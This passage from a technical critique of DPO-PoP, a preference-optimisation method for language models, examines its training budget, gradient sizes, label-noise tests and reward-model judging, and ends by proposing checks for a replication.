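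This bound treats the test data separately from the training data, so it can also apply when the two differ. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, had the smallest average reward differences (8.8) but was 78.4 per cent accurate. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which focuses more on safety, had larger differences (10.8) and was 74.0 per cent accurate. SHP's connectivity to the test set was more than four times that of HH-RLHF. For DPO-PoP, this suggests checking whether the pairs that random sampling favours cover the new test data better, before crediting the size of the margins.

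### Longer training and a harder push

DPO-PoP uses two comparisons per preference, so it trains on twice as many examples as plain DPO. At a batch size of 64, the main experiments have 1,875 updates instead of about 940. The experiment with GPT-4.1-mini has up to 156 instead of 78, and with so few, the extra updates could matter a great deal, as they may have in the separate test with 7,500 preferences.

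Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the training budget is doubled, and their July 2026 revision adds baselines that train for two passes through the preferences. These baselines are the right comparison for the number of updates, but they don't equalise the mix of preferences used in training. Two passes show every preference twice, while random sampling still draws the strong ones more often.

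DPO-PoP can also push responses apart harder at each update, whether or not its labels are right. Suppose the model's reward differences for two preferences are 3 and 1. Under plain DPO, the gradient sizes are 0.047 and 0.269, which average 0.158. Under DPO-PoP, if the first preference is labeled stronger, the margin is 1 and the gradient size is 0.119. If the second is labeled stronger, the margin is 3 and the gradient size is 0.881. With labels chosen by coin flip, the average is exactly 0.5, about three times as large as under plain DPO.

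The same average holds for any two positive reward differences up to the limit of 10, because the two possible gradients always add up to 1. Under plain DPO, the gradient shrinks as the model separates the responses, but under DPO-PoP with random labels the average gradient does not, because the margins grow with the rewards. Correct labels make the gradient smaller, but in this example it is still 0.119 for the stronger preference, compared with 0.047 under plain DPO.

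DPO-PoP should therefore move the policy further from the reference policy than plain DPO does with the same settings. A developer could get a similar effect from plain DPO by lowering $\beta$ or raising the learning rate. Chittepu and colleagues used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same learning rate for both methods, so part of the gain might disappear if each method had its own best settings. They plot both the win rate and the divergence from the reference policy during training. Comparing the methods at equal divergence would be fairer than comparing them at the end of training.

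The fixed-margin baseline isn't enough to show whether the strength labels helped, because the comparison includes only one fixed margin, 1. A better control would use a fixed margin equal to the average margin in DPO-PoP. If that control did as well as DPO-PoP, the developer could stop paying for strength labels.

### What happened when the labels were wrong

The most direct way to test whether strength labels help is to corrupt them and see what changes. Chittepu and colleagues flipped the labels at random with a probability of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.5, a label carries no information about which preference is stronger.

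Win rates and correlations with the score differences both fell as the noise increased, under both kinds of sampling. This is the paper's best evidence that the labels helped the model write better responses. Accuracy, however, fell marginally under random sampling and rose slightly under iterative sampling, so the 9-point gain in accuracy cannot depend on knowing which preference in a pair is stronger.

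Chittepu and colleagues suggest that noise acts as a regulariser, stopping iterative sampling from overfitting to weak preferences. But flipping the labels makes the model train more on weak preferences, because they are usually the weaker member of a pair and a flip makes them the stronger one. The table shows how often preferences are the stronger member, with two comparisons per preference.

| Dataset | Weakest tenth | Middle tenth | Strongest tenth | Accuracy |
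|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, correct labels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Iterative, half flipped | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | slightly higher |
| Random, correct labels | 0.2 | 2 | 3.8 | 71% |
| Random, half flipped | 2 | 2 | 2 | slightly lower |

Extra training on weak preferences could explain why accuracy rose in the second row, but not why it differs by about 9 points between the first row and the last, where every preference is the stronger member equally often. Correct margins could explain that difference, but the second row has even higher accuracy without them. In the smaller test with 7,500 preferences, iterative sampling was only about one point more accurate than random sampling at two comparisons per preference. Until the cause is known, a developer should be wary of choosing iterative sampling for its accuracy.

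The table also makes the improvement in win rates harder to interpret. Under random sampling, flipping half of the labels removes both the information in the margins and the extra weight on strong preferences, and either change could lower the win rate. Training with plain DPO on the stronger members of the correctly labelled comparisons, without margins, would separate the two effects.

The July 2026 revision adds a second noise test in which a setting called the temperature controls how random the labels are. Results held up even at a temperature of 16. If the strengths are in UltraFeedback points and the temperature divides the difference between them inside a logistic function, a difference of 2 points would give the right label only 53 per cent of the time. The labels would then be almost random, so strength information could not contribute much to the performance of a model that does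 equally well with them. That would be hard to reconcile with the falling win rates in the first test. If the strengths are on a much larger scale, the labels would be more accurate and the two tests would not conflict.

A test that adds noise to strength labels has to leave the direction of each preference unchanged. *Beyond Binary Preferences* includes a control trained on completely random grades, which scored 53 per cent on RewardBench, close to chance, down from 84 per cent. But those grades record both which response is better and by how much, so randomizing them destroyed both kinds of information, and the control can't show the effect of strength alone.

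Accuracy may also be too insensitive a measure for noise tests. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on reward models trained with some of the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The average reward difference halved when 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for one model and 33 per cent for another, but accuracy did not follow the same pattern. With half of the labels swapped, the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A model that can learn less from its labels may rely on length instead, so this correlation is worth measuring in every noise condition.

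### Who judges the responses

The win rates are computed with UltraRM, which was trained on UltraFeedback. A policy that learns the preferences behind that dataset's scores will score well with UltraRM, whether or not people would like its responses. AlpacaEval is a somewhat more independent test, and random sampling did better there too. However, GPT-4 models both scored UltraFeedback and judge AlpacaEval, so the scores and judgments may reflect some of the same preferences.

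Longer responses are an obvious possible explanation for higher win rates. In the main experiment, length does not seem to account for random sampling's result, since its AlpacaEval responses were 3 per cent longer than plain DPO's, while those from score margins were 6 per cent longer and won less often. In the experiment with GPT-4.1-mini labels, DPO-PoP produced the longest responses, 8 per cent longer than plain DPO's in the earlier version's figures. The UltraRM win rates are not corrected for length.

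Chittepu and colleagues show all six models' responses to two prompts, along with the UltraRM reward for each response. One prompt is a request for popular street food vendors in Austin, Texas.

| Method | Vendors listed | UltraRM reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-PoP, random | 10 | 5.69 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 8 | 1.38 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Plain DPO | 5 | 0.44 |
| Score margins | 5 | −0.09 |
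| Loss scaled by scores | 5 | −2.16 |

UltraRM's rewards follow the number of vendors and do not seem to depend on whether the descriptions are true. The top response describes La Condesa as a colourful cart that specialises in seafood, and the bottom one describes it as a trendy Mexican restaurant, so at least one of them is wrong.

The other prompt asks whether a product review is flattering or unflattering. All six models correctly answered "unflattering". UltraRM gave 5.06 to the response from random sampling, which adds a short explanation, and −2.28 to a response with only a one-sentence answer and a confidence level. Many users would be content with the shorter response. Two prompts prove little about the whole test set, but this one shows that a response can earn a much higher UltraRM reward without being more correct.

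As a precaution, Pukdee and colleagues discarded the original labels of their UltraFeedback test set and relabeled it with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Chittepu and colleagues could also score their existing responses with an outside reward model, without training anything new. A panel of people who don't know which method produced each response would be better still.

### Checks for a new experiment

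As of October 2026, no independent replication of DPO-PoP appears to have been published, and no large AI laboratory has publicly reported training on strength comparisons. In their July 2026 revision, Chittepu and colleagues say they will release their code once a conference accepts the paper. The September 2026 work by Khorasani and colleagues takes its margins from graded labels, so it does not test strength comparisons either. A developer who wants to use them should therefore plan a small experiment with these checks:

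- Train one model with the strength labels shuffled and the direction of every preference intact, as Kaufmann and colleagues did for ResponseRank. A gain that survives the shuffling does not come from strength information.
- Give every method the same number of updates, and compare the policies at the same divergence from the reference policy. Include a fixed margin as large as the average adaptive one.
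- Report accuracy separately for weak, medium and strong preferences, using strength judgements that played no part in training.
- Compare the lengths of the responses, and use win rates that correct for length.
- Have people judge the final responses, or use a reward model trained on other data.
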